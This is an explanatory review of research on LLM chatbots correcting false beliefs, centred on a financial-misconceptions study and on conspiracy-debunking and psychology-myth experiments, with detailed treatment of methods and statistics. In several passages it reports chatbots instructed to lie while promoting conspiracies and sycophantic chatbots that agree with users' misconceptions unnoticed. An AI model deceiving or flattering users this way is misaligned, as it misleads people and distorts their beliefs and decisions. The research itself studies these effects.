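# Matching a chatbot's explanations to the user's level when correcting false beliefs

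## How chatbot experiments correct a false belief and measure the change

ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), computer programs trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions and hold a conversation in ordinary language. Since 2022, a growing number of researchers have tested whether these chatbots can change what people think. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of that research, uses "persuasion" to mean any deliberate effort to change what someone thinks, feels or does in a direction chosen beforehand. Correcting a false belief is persuasion in this sense, and expert knowledge determines the direction. Depending on how many technical terms a chatbot uses and how much background it assumes, its explanation may match the user's level of knowledge or be above or below it, which may affect how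 much the user's belief changes.

Good management helps a company, but it doesn't always make the company's stock a better buy. Other investors also know that the company is well run and have already bid up its shares, so today's buyer does unusually well only if the company beats the expectations already reflected in the price. The belief that better-run companies are always better stocks to buy was one of ten mistaken statements that Ross, So and Lo (2026) put to American adults in full-time work in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*. In the second of their three studies, 159 of 721 participants rated it highest, more than chose any other statement.

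Ross and colleagues gave a chatbot instructions for two styles of explanation. One version called for words a middle schooler would understand and banned "stocks", "portfolio" and "market". An answer in this style might say that everyone knows which shop makes the best bikes, so that shop charges more, and a great bike at a very high price is no bargain. The other version called for the tone of a quantitative analyst, who values investments with mathematical models. An answer in this style might make the same point in a way that demands far more of the reader, saying that public information about management is already in the price, so management quality by itself should earn no return beyond what the stock's exposure to known risk factors explains. Explanations pitched too low corrected the false belief much less than those matched to the user's level, while explanations pitched too high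 did about as well as matched ones.

### Rate, explain, talk, rate again

A participant in these experiments first rates all ten statements on a scale from -100 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), with 0 as neutral. Nobody tells her the statements are false. Suppose she gives her highest rating, +60, to the one about better-run companies. She then sees that statement with her rating and a question about why she finds it compelling. She might write that good managers make good decisions and that profits follow.

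Her explanation becomes the opening message of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model also receives a prompt, a set of instructions that she does not see. The prompt includes the statement, her rating, the opposite claim and the reasons why that claim is right, based on explanations the researchers collected from finance professors. It also contains instructions to refer to her own reasoning and keep each reply to a few sentences. After the conversation, she rates the statement again on the same scale, then scores the chatbot from 1 to 7 on qualities such as how convincing and competent it seemed.

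The prompt describes the participant's rating as a number out of 100 on which 50 means "uncertain", although participants answered on the scale from -100 to 100. Unless the survey software converted the numbers first, the prompt would have presented someone who mildly agreed, at +40, as mildly doubtful.

Asking users for their reasons before the conversation gives the chatbot specific points to answer. Two people can hold the same false belief for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may address neither person's. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) based their method on this idea in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, and Ross and colleagues adapted the method to finance.

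### The conspiracy experiments behind the method

Conspiracy theories were a hard test because many psychologists held that people believe them to satisfy needs such as certainty or a feeling of control. If so, facts should do little to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected instead that earlier rebuttals had been too general. They asked American participants to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, summarized each description in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis excluded people who rated their theory below 50.

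In the first study, a random 60% of participants then discussed their theory with the model, which had instructions to "very effectively persuade" them against it. The others talked with the same model about an unrelated topic: the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

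Belief in the chosen theory fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed it than among those who had talked about something else. In relative terms, belief dropped by 21% in the first group and by 1% in the second. A second study with slightly different wording found a difference of 12.3 points and a drop of 19%. The usual summary is therefore an average reduction of roughly 20%. Most people did not abandon their theory, however. In the first study, 27% of those who discussed it ended below the midpoint of the scale.

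Costello and colleagues contacted the participants of the first study again after 10 days and after two months, and found that average belief had barely changed since the end of the conversation. Nearly a third of the participants had dropped out by the second follow-up, but those who dropped out of the group that had discussed its theories had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed. In the 1.2% of cases where the participant had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, belief did not fall. This suggests that the chatbot was not simply talking people out of whatever they believed, though the evidence is weak because there were so few cases.

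In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the study, a public notice that a paper is under examination. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a summary from the journal's publisher, reported that the analysis had not applied its screening rules as the article described, and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public data. Costello told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that no finding would change. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told the same outlet that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. In September 2026 the authors posted a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Its main analyses cover 2,044 people, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract, and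 it again reports a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points predate the correction and may change slightly.

Later experiments give better grounds for trusting the method than the repaired data alone. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the procedure with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and found that belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the conspiracy theory and by 1.4 points after an unrelated one. The unrelated conversation matters because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. In the 2024 study, participants wrote out their evidence before the first rating, which might have distorted that rating. *Just the Facts* also reports a test in which the rating came before the writing. Belief fell by 10.3 points, compared with 10.9 in the usual order.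 This test applies directly to the version used by Ross and colleagues, who also take the first rating before they ask for reasons.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, report that these conversations reduce belief even when people think the AI is human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that chatbots also reduce belief in conspiracy theories about health.

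### Which way the belief moved

A misconception is a belief that expert knowledge shows to be false. The initial belief is the rating a person gives a statement of the misconception before the conversation, and the belief shift is the change in that rating after the conversation.

Researchers need to measure the direction of a change in belief as well as its size. Ross and colleagues give the example of two people who both start at +60, one of whom ends at +40 and the other at +80. Both have moved 20 points, but the first has moved closer to the truth and the second further from it. If a researcher averaged only the sizes, the chatbot would appear to have an effect of 20 points, even though it had produced no net correction.

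In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. When the researchers' instructions allowed lying, the chatbots could raise average belief substantially as well as lower it.

Ross and colleagues therefore attach a sign to each shift. For participant $i$, with ratings $\text{Pre}_i$ before the conversation and $\text{Post}_i$ after it:

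$$\Delta_i = \text{Pre}_i - \text{Post}_i$$

$$\tilde{\Delta}_i = \text{sign}(\text{Pre}_i) \times \Delta_i$$

The term $\text{sign}(\text{Pre}_i)$ equals 1 if the initial belief is positive and -1 if it is negative. For the person who goes from +60 to +40, the difference is 20 and the sign is 1, so she scores 20 points of correction. The person who goes from +60 to +80 scores -20.

The formula measures how far a person moves away from their initial view, whether or not that view was correct. Someone who rightly rejects a misconception at -60 and then softens to -40 would score +20, although her view has become less accurate. This problem does not arise in these studies because each conversation concerns a misconception that the participant agreed with, so the formula reduces to the first rating minus the second. The paper's regression tables reverse the sign, so an entry of -30 means 30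 points of correction.

A correction can make people less sure of a false belief without leading them to reject it. In the first study by Ross and colleagues, average ratings of the misconceptions fell towards zero but not below it, where they would have indicated disagreement.

Ross and colleagues count a participant as entrenched, or further into the misconception, if the second rating is at least 5 points further in the direction of the initial belief. A person who starts at +60 must therefore reach at least +65. This yes-or-no measure can reveal harm that an average hides when a few large corrections outweigh many small moves the wrong way. It can't register entrenchment near the top of the scale, since someone who starts at +98 has no room to move another 5 points. Some people will also cross the threshold just because their ratings vary from one time to the next, so an entrenchment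 rate means little without a comparison group.

### Arms, coefficients and standard errors

Such a comparison group is one arm of an experiment, meaning one of the groups to which researchers assign participants, usually at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, so researchers can attribute a difference afterwards to what each group did.

Researchers usually estimate that difference with a regression, an equation that predicts an outcome from one or more other quantities. With one treatment arm and one control arm, the simplest version is

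$$\text{shift}_i = a + b \times \text{treatment}_i + \text{error}_i$$

where $\text{treatment}_i$ is 1 for people in the treatment arm and 0 for everyone else. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are coefficients. Here $a$ is the average shift in the control arm and $b$ is how much larger the average shift is in the treatment arm. In the GPT-5.2 experiment $a$ would be 1.4 points and $b$ would be 13.2, the gap between 14.6 and 1.4. Researchers often add the initial belief to the equation as a further term, in case one arm happened to start with stronger beliefs. Costello and colleagues did so, and their estimate of the gap came to 13.1 points. It barely changed, as one would expect after random assignment.

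The standard error expresses roughly how much a coefficient would vary from one sample of people to another. The 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, shows which values fit the data reasonably well. In their first study, Ross and colleagues had each participant discuss a misconception and a neutral statement with no correct answer, such as whether cats are better pets than dogs. Belief in the misconception fell by 29.7 points more than belief in the neutral statement, with a standard error of 4.45. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between about 21 and 38 points, but a difference of zero would fit the data very badly. Papers often report how badly zero fits as a p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were really no difference.

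Relative to the length of the scale, the effect of nearly 30 points on the financial scale is about the same size as the effect in the first conspiracy study. It is almost twice as large in points, but the financial scale is 200 points long and the conspiracy scale only 100.

A preregistration is a dated plan, filed before researchers collect their data, that sets out what they will measure, whom they will exclude and which analyses they will run. It stops them from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. Ross and colleagues preregistered all three of their studies, and the 2024 conspiracy experiments were also preregistered. But a plan does not guarantee that the computer code follows its rules, as the trouble with the 2024 data shows.

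### Are financial mistakes easier to correct?

Ross and colleagues argue that financial misconceptions should in principle be easier to correct than conspiracy beliefs. In their view, conspiracy beliefs express a person's identity, draw on distrust of institutions and are built to resist disproof. Financial misconceptions come from everyday mental shortcuts, such as judging by whatever comes easily to mind or expecting recent trends to continue. An investor who favours well-run companies because they look like good investments probably isn't attached to the idea, and she can see her mistake once someone explains that price matters too.

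They argue this but did not test it, since none of their studies compares the two kinds of belief. Their introduction also contains a reason to doubt it. They describe the errors behind poor financial decisions as remarkably resistant to correction, and note that warning people about such an error does little to prevent it.

The claim about conspiracy beliefs is also open to question. In *Just the Facts*, participants who called their theory very or extremely important to their view of the world still lowered their belief by 8 points on average after evidence-based conversations. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report reductions even for beliefs with deep ties to religion and ethnicity. Identity may slow a correction without preventing it, and the advantage of financial topics may be small.

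Ross and colleagues point out a drawback of financial topics. A misconception about stocks looks harmless compared with a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot without instructions to correct it may agree with the user.

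## What a conversation needs before it corrects anything

A chatbot may agree with an investor's mistake, and Ross and colleagues conclude that it needs corrective intent to argue against it. Corrective intent here means an instruction to change the user's mind about the misconception. In their first study, they measure how much beliefs change when the chatbot has this instruction, and in their second, they compare conversations with and without it. However, the chatbot without the instruction also lacked the evidence against the misconception, and experiments on conspiracy beliefs suggest that the evidence accounts for most of the change in belief.

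### A misconception and a matter of taste

Participants in the first study had two discussions in random order, one about the misconception they rated highest and one about the neutral statement they rated highest. One such neutral statement was that you can learn more from school than from YouTube. Ross and colleagues recruited 423 people and analysed data from 239 of them. Almost everyone they excluded had failed the relevance filter, which required at least three on-topic messages.

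Belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than the other belief did. If conversation simply softened people's opinions, the two should have fallen by similar amounts. However, they may have started from different ratings, and a higher rating has further to fall. A regression that adjusts for the initial belief gives a smaller gap, 17.7 points for a belief that starts at neutral.

Average belief in the misconceptions stopped short of disagreement, so Ross and colleagues infer that the chatbot corrected people and did not just overwhelm them with counterarguments. But the average would also be near zero if half the participants came to reject the statement and the other half still believed it.

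The paper gives only one prompt for this study, with blanks for the statement, the opposite claim and the reasons for that claim. If both conversations used this prompt, the chatbot tried just as hard to talk people out of preferring school to YouTube as it did to correct their financial mistakes, but only the financial conversation would have had expert knowledge behind it. People may also hold on to their tastes for reasons that no argument can address.

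Participants who rated their financial knowledge below average changed their beliefs more than those who rated it above average. Because of this difference, the researchers varied the level of explanation in their third study.

### Told to correct, told to discuss

In their second study, Ross and colleagues randomly assigned 785 people to four arms and analysed data from 721. In one arm, the chatbot had the corrective instructions from the first study. In another, it discussed the belief with the participant without trying to change it. In the third, participants wrote out their reasons for the belief without a chatbot. In the fourth, they wrote definitions of financial terms as a distractor task.

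Ratings fell even after the distractor task, which involved no argument. The paper's regression implies a fall of about 10 points for someone who starts at the study's average of +56. Regression to the mean, the drift of extreme ratings towards milder ones, is especially likely here because the researchers followed up only each person's highest rating.

The chatbot with corrective instructions produced 49 points more correction than the distractor task. Adding the 10 points that disappear anyway would bring the average participant from +56 to close to neutral. Discussion without those instructions produced 2.4 points less correction than the distractor task, and writing out reasons produced 0.8 points less. Neither figure differs reliably from zero. With a standard error of 3.4 points, the result for discussion is compatible with anything from about 9 points of harm to 4 points of benefit,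 which rules out a large correction.

The 49-point figure is probably somewhat too high. Ross and colleagues applied the relevance filter only to the corrective arm because, they said, no other arm involved a multi-turn conversation, although the prompt for the discussion arm also includes instructions for handling follow-up questions. The filter removed 41 of the 185 people remaining in the corrective arm, presumably those who engaged least. If those 41 had moved no more than people in the distractor arm, the effect would have been about 38 points, still far larger than in any other arm.

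### When discussion deepens the mistake

Individual beliefs in the discussion arm changed more than the average shows. After the distractor task, 10.8% of participants had passed the 5-point threshold for entrenchment, compared with 19.6% of those who wrote out their reasons and 27.6% of those who discussed the belief with the neutral chatbot. In the corrective arm, the rate was about 8%, not reliably different from the distractor arm.

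Ross and colleagues tried thresholds from 1 to 20 points, not just 5, and discussion led to more entrenchment than the distractor task at every one. The difference between discussing and writing is less certain. After adjustment for initial belief and choice of misconception, it was 9.1 percentage points (p = 0.038), so the chatbot may have added little to the effect of putting one's reasons into words.

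If entrenchment rose while the average barely changed, discussion must have spread people's beliefs further apart. Some people moved further into the misconception, and others probably moved away from it more than they would have after the distractor task. The paper's warning that chatbots without corrective intent "may systematically worsen" misconceptions fits what happened to some users, but the average user ended up about where they would have after the distractor task.

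One possible cause is that a chatbot makes a belief seem reasonable by discussing it without objection. Ross and colleagues favour this explanation but say they cannot test it directly. GPT-4o may also have endorsed some of the beliefs outright. The researchers asked it five times how far it agreed with each of ten misconceptions and ten corresponding correct claims. Its average rating for several of the misconceptions was positive, and on some topics its answers changed between agreement and disagreement from one attempt to the next. GPT-4o could therefore have expressed doubt to one person and agreement to another who held the same misconception, which would make their ratings diverge.

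### What the neutral chatbot lacked

The two chatbots in the second study differed in more than intent. The prompt for the discussion arm left out the opposite claim and the finance professors' reasons for it. It also told the model to "maintain neutrality" and to help the user reflect, "not to change their mind in any particular direction". A model that follows those instructions has to hold back even good objections. The experiment shows that intent, expert reasons and freedom to disagree work in combination and that a chatbot with none of them does not correct false beliefs, but it cannot show that intent is the necessary part.

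The neutral chatbot also differs from the ones most people use. *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Zaino's MIT summary of a talk by Eric So, one of the three researchers, calls it an "off-the-shelf LLM" and attributes its weak effect partly to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users and agree with them. But the study's chatbot was told to stay neutral about the user's beliefs, which an off-the-shelf chatbot is not. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot whether better-run companies are better stocks to buy might get a correction, an endorsement or a bit of both. The second study did not test an ordinary chatbot, so we can't tell from it which response they would get.

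### Taking the conspiracy conversation apart

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues varied intent and evidence separately. For the first of two experiments, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory went through one of eight versions of the procedure with GPT-4. One version closely followed the 2024 conversations and lowered belief by 10.9 points on the 100-point scale. Each of the others changed a single feature of that version.

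In one variant the researchers told the model to provide accurate information about the theory and did not mention persuasion, and belief fell by 11.6 points. In another they told it to persuade people and make clear that it considered the theory false, but without using evidence, reasoning or alternative explanations. Belief fell by only 3.8 points. The model used stories and feelings instead, and in 91% of these conversations its first message asked the participant to think about the people the events had affected, such as the victims of 9/11.

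None of the other changes detectably weakened the effect. Belief fell by 13.8 points when replies were about half as long, by 9.1 points when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 points when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate. The second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, compared the full conversation with a single message tailored to the participant's reasons. The message lowered belief by 11.8 points and the conversation by 14.6. After adjustment, the message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Continuing the conversation after a good first answer may help, but most of the correction does not depend on it.

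These experiments could miss moderate differences. The first could reliably detect a change only if the change removed more than half of the effect, so a variant that was a quarter less effective might have looked as good as the original. The informative chatbot also wasn't fully neutral. Its prompt asked it to explain why the claims behind the theory were true or false and what that meant for the theory as a whole, so it still gave users a verdict.

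Consistent with the experimental comparison, belief fell further in conversations where the model's first message relied more on factual rebuttal or credible sources, while efforts to build rapport made no detectable difference. Deference to AI does not explain the effect either. In a pooled analysis with the 2024 experiments, people who trusted AI more did change their minds more, but even those well below average in trust moved 10.7 points more than people who had talked about something unrelated. Costello and colleagues point out that evidence is a fairly broad category here. Banning it removed specific facts, citations and precise claims all at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

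The table shows the financial and conspiracy experiments side by side. The financial results are measured relative to the distractor task, and the conspiracy results are simple before-and-after changes.

| Belief | Instructions to the chatbot | Aim to change the user's mind? | Evidence against the belief? | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Correct the misconception | Yes | Supplied in the prompt | 49 points out of 200 |
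| Financial | Discuss and stay neutral | No | Not supplied | None |
| Conspiracy | Persuade | Yes | Allowed | 10.9 points out of 100 |
| Conspiracy | Inform | No | Required | 11.6 points out of 100 |
| Conspiracy | Persuade without evidence | Yes | Forbidden | 3.8 points out of 100 |

How much a chatbot reduces a false belief depends more on the evidence it presents than on whether it is trying to persuade. Every chatbot that could present a case against the belief reduced it substantially, including the one that had no instruction to persuade. The chatbot that was told to persuade but could not present a case reduced the belief about a third as much as the original chatbot did.

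Intent may still matter because it can bring evidence into the conversation. GPT-4 could produce plenty of evidence against the claim that the moon landing was faked when the researchers asked it for information, but GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers about whether several of the financial misconceptions were mistakes at all. On such topics, a request for information might not yield a correction, and explicit instructions with the professors' reasons attached would give the model a direction it lacked. Both sets of results would be consistent with this explanation. A direct test would add an arm to the financial experiment in which the chatbot has the professors' reasons and is free to disagree, but is not instructed to change anyone's mind.

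### Chatbots that go along with the user

A small experiment in another field comes close to that test. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who knew basic machine learning to fix two faulty programs that make predictions from data. Each student used a different chatbot for each program, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions identified misconceptions in the student's questions and passed them to the chatbot. The researchers told one chatbot to be sycophantic. They didn't tell the other to agree or to correct, but it tended to correct the misconceptions anyway.

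The students rated statements about each task before and after using the chatbot. Initially wrong ratings moved towards the truth with the uninstructed chatbot but showed no reliable improvement with the sycophantic one. Students also achieved about half of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the uninstructed chatbot, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one. 71% of the students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other, and on average they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. When a chatbot agrees with a user's misconception, the user may have no reason to suspect that anything went wrong.

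The size of these differences is uncertain because there were so few students. The students' total number of correct beliefs did not differ reliably between the chatbots, so the benefit was mainly greater confidence in the right answers. Corrections did not always succeed. One student believed that their program could not be overfitting (learning the quirks of its training data instead of a general pattern). When the chatbot said directly that it was, the student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability.

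The uninstructed chatbot had an advantage over an ordinary one, because another model had already spotted the misconceptions for it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested a chatbot without that help. Their 1,500 participants worked on tasks from a set of 30, including dividing money between investments and forecasting the stock market. Each participant said which way they were leaning and was then randomly assigned either to talk to a chatbot before deciding or to decide right away. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

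Even so, the chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. Participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot (a standard deviation measures how widely the choices vary from person to person). On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart. The chatbot moved people more when it gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts, which again suggests that the information caused the shift. A version told to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than having no chatbot.

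Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report a similar benefit for political facts in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. People who researched a topic with a chatbot afterwards believed more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent as people who used a search engine. According to the UK AI Security Institute, where most of the researchers worked, this held even for chatbots instructed to be more persuasive.

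Neither study focused on each person's most firmly held misconception, and an initial leaning on an unfamiliar task is probably easier to change than a settled view about stocks. But both studies give reason to doubt that an ordinary chatbot would behave like the neutral one in the financial experiment.

### How long a correction lasts

Ross and colleagues invited participants from their first study back after 10 days and found that the correction had lasted among the 114 of 278 (41%) who returned. Those who returned resembled those who didn't in age, gender, education, income and financial literacy, but the paper does not report whether the two groups had changed their minds equally. If people who found the chatbot convincing were more likely to return, the follow-up would exaggerate how well the correction held. Everyone in the study had discussed a misconception, so there was no untreated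 group to show how far ratings fall over 10 days on their own.

Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, did follow such a group. They recruited 375 people who believed at least one popular myth about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first discussed their most strongly held myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model instructed to address it. The second read a textbook-style passage of similar length on the scientific evidence about theirs. The third talked to the model about an unrelated subject. Everyone rated the myths from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers contacted them again after 10 days and two months.

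The next table shows how much lower belief was in the dialogue arm than in each of the other arms, after adjusting for initial belief.

| Time of rating | Dialogue compared with textbook passage | 95% confidence interval | Dialogue compared with unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 9.8 points | 3.0 to 16.5 | 36.6 points |
| After 10 days | 12.2 points | 3.0 to 21.3 | 29.1 points |
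| After two months | 8.1 points | -1.1 to 17.3 | 20.0 points |

The dialogue's lead over the textbook passage was therefore still statistically reliable at 10 days but not at two months. Corbett and Tangen describe the two arms as converging, but the averages only weakly support that. Among people who completed every survey, the unadjusted gap was 9.9 points immediately after the session, 13.5 points at 10 days and 9.4 points at two months. The final gap was close to the first, and the study was too small to estimate a gap of that size precisely, so the lead may be fading or may be steady but modest.

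Most of the benefit came from reading the evidence in any form. Immediately afterwards, the textbook passage had lowered belief by 26.8 points more than the unrelated chat had, nearly three quarters of what the dialogue achieved. That is close to the 79% that a single message retained in the conspiracy experiment. The passages addressed the myths only indirectly, by explaining the general science, and a more direct refutation might have narrowed the gap further.

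An untreated arm matters at follow-up because belief can fall without a correction. Members of the comparison group talked about pets, firefighters or healthcare, yet their average belief in the myth fell from 89 before the session to 78 after 10 days and 75 after two months. Ross and colleagues could have counted some of the same drift in their own follow-up as lasting correction. The comparison group's decline also explains much of the drop in the last column of the table. Between the end of the session and the two-month survey, average belief rose by about 5 points in the dialogue arm and fell by 10 in the comparison group.

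Even a lasting correction may not change beliefs about other topics. In the psychology study, belief in myths that weren't discussed fell no more after the dialogue than in the other groups. The 2024 conspiracy conversations, by contrast, also weakened belief in other conspiracy theories. Corbett and Tangen suggest that conspiracy theories support one another as parts of a wider worldview, whereas myths about psychology are isolated errors. Financial misconceptions may be more like the myths, since learning why a well-run company can be a poor investment doesn't teach someone about the hidden costs of commission-free trading.

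A chatbot's corrections may not teach people to spot new errors by themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake over a month, with a chatbot that argued against their wrong answers. Accuracy rose by 21% on average during the sessions with the chatbot. When the participants judged new items without it, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. The study had no comparison group without the chatbot, so fatigue or fading interest may have contributed to the decline.

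## What it means to match an explanation to a user, and whether models can do it

Evidence accounts for most of the correction in these conversations, but people can only weigh evidence they understand. To match an explanation to a user, a chatbot has to estimate how much that person knows and then write at that level. Researchers have found sizeable errors in both steps.

### How much the user knows

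User sophistication is how much a person knows about the subject. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate themselves, testing them or recording their education. Ross and colleagues used self-ratings, asking participants to estimate their percentile rank among individual investors in the United States by choosing one of seven levels, from "I know much less than most investors" to "I am among the most knowledgeable investors". A person's answer depends on both what she knows and what she thinks other investors know. Someone who works alongside fund managers may rank herself lower than an equally knowledgeable person whose friends have never bought a share.

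The FINRA Foundation's *Investors in the United States* (2025) compares self-ratings with quiz scores for 2,861 Americans who hold investments outside their retirement accounts. Of these investors, 56% rated their knowledge at 5 or more on a 7-point scale. They answered an average of 6.0 of 11 quiz questions correctly, compared with 4.1 for people who rated themselves at 3 or less, so self-ratings are somewhat informative. But the confident group also gave more wrong answers, 3.5 compared with 2.8, because they chose "don't know" much less often. When people tried to answer a question, the confident group was right 63% of the time and the unconfident group 59%, so much of the gap in scores comes from the confident group's greater willingness to answer.

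One quiz question is about buying on margin, which means buying shares partly with borrowed money. An investor puts in $500, borrows another $500 and buys $1,000 worth of stock. The stock loses half its value and she sells it. The $500 from the sale repays the loan, so she has nothing left. Only 20% of investors got this right. Among those who had bought on margin, 75% got it wrong.

An investor might often buy on margin, rank herself above 70% of other investors and still miss that question. A chatbot that matched her self-rating would use the language of portfolio theory, and an experimenter would record the explanation as matched even though it was above her tested knowledge. A cautious investor who knows a good deal but ranks herself below average would get beginner's language, and the experimenter would again record a match. Since explanations pitched too low corrected least, relying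 on self-ratings may be a worse mistake with people who underrate themselves.

A test avoids this problem if it covers the right topic. *A decade of tracking financial literacy in America* (Yakoboski, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 28 questions on eight areas of personal finance, including saving, borrowing and insurance. American adults answered 47% of them correctly. An eight-question version closely tracks the full test, and an experimenter could easily add it to a survey. However, its only question on investing is about whether a fund that holds many companies is safer than a single stock, and someone could answer that correctly while knowing nothing about margin.

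Education is easy to record but is an even rougher guide. TIAA, the financial company whose research institute helps run the survey, reports that people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 61% of the same 28 questions correctly on average, compared with 30% for people without a high school diploma. The gap is large, but the graduates still missed about two questions in five, and an advanced degree in another field, such as chemistry, does not teach anyone how financial bonds work.

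An ordinary chatbot often has no rating, test score or diploma to go on, so it must infer the user's level from what the user types. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, had GPT-4 Turbo label about 25,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It classed 64% of the users as novices but Copilot's answers as proficient or expert in 77% of the conversations. Users seemed less satisfied when the answers were below their level. This is only a correlation, and a model estimated both satisfaction and expertise.

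A person's level can also change from one question to the next. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 students rated their expertise for each of the 1,270 questions they asked a chatbot. Their ratings rose and fell within a session as they became familiar with a topic or met concepts they did not know. Answers written for the self-rated level scored 4.36 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.71 for ordinary answers. Park and colleagues caution that self-rated expertise may not match real proficiency, and a satisfied student has not necessarily learned more.

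The financial study used one overall rank per person, which is even coarser. Every participant held a mistaken belief about the topic of their conversation, regardless of how highly they ranked themselves as investors.

### What makes an explanation demanding

Explanation sophistication is how much vocabulary, background knowledge and technical content an explanation requires of its reader. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, studied what people want to change when an answer is too sophisticated for them. Sixteen people, most with a background in science or engineering, used a chatbot to explore scientific topics they knew little about. A slider let them switch each answer between five levels of complexity. When they moved the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter text.

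Panigrahi and August made these wishes measurable. They defined jargon as the share of an answer's words that are not on a list of 3,000 familiar English words, had a model count the separate facts in each answer, and measured length in characters.

The background knowledge an explanation assumes is harder to measure. A writer can leave out a step that an expert would fill in without noticing, or use ordinary words in a special sense. A check against a list of familiar words would probably not flag "selling short", because both words are common, but only 23% of the investors in the FINRA Foundation survey could pick out its meaning (selling borrowed shares).

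Length is the least reliable sign of the four, because a text can become simpler and longer at once. "She bought the shares partly with money she borrowed from her broker" states the same fact as "She bought on margin" in three times as many words, but a beginner can follow it. Researchers call this elaborative simplification. In an example from Panigrahi and August, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was supposed to make a text more complex. The text grew longer but ended up with less jargon and fewer facts, because the added words explained the term "meta-reason" in plain language.

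### Matching, simplifying and other kinds of tailoring

Matching an explanation to a user differs from simplifying it, because matching may make the explanation more demanding. In their first two studies, Ross and colleagues told the corrective chatbot to use simple language that an average person would understand, so a professional investor and a complete beginner got the same plain style. They varied the level only in the third study, pitching the explanation at the user's self-rating (matched), well above it (above-level) or well below it (below-level).

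Matching the level also differs from answering a person's own reasons. If someone favours well-run companies for their profits, the chatbot can reply that the share price already reflects those profits, in either a child's vocabulary or an analyst's. Ross and colleagues varied the level in the third study but told the chatbot to refer to the user's reasoning in all three arms.

A chatbot can also tailor its appeal to someone's values or personality. It might tell an anxious saver that overpaying for a popular company puts her retirement money at risk, and tell a competitive one that she can't beat other investors by buying what they all admire. These appeals address different motives, but neither is harder to understand than the other.

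### Seven levels of financial language

The prompt for the matched arm describes a style for each of the seven self-ratings and gives GPT-4o the user's rating. The lowest level, the middle-schooler style, suggests phrases such as "be careful of fees that take your money" and bans all financial terms, even "investment". The ban is a severe restriction because the chatbot has to rebut misconceptions about stocks, funds and trading without naming those subjects.

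At the middle level, for people who consider themselves about average, the chatbot may use the vocabulary of mainstream financial news, such as ETFs (funds whose shares trade on an exchange), expense ratios (a fund's yearly fee as a percentage of the money in it) and volatility (how much prices swing). It may not use options, Greek letters or ideas from academic finance. At the top level, the prompt forbids nothing and calls for graduate-level concepts such as asset-pricing models and the Black-Scholes formula for valuing options.

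The levels in between add terms gradually. "Mutual fund" and "401(k)", a common American retirement plan, become acceptable two steps above the bottom. The Sharpe ratio, which compares an investment's return with its risk, appears one step below the top.

The above-level prompt contains only the top style, and the below-level prompt contains only the bottom style. Anyone in the above-level arm therefore gets the quantitative analyst, whether she ranked herself as average or as a complete beginner. To ensure the differences were unmistakable, Ross and colleagues also told the chatbot to make the match "heavy-handed" in the matched arm and the mismatch "jarring" in the other two. A good human adviser would probably adjust more subtly.

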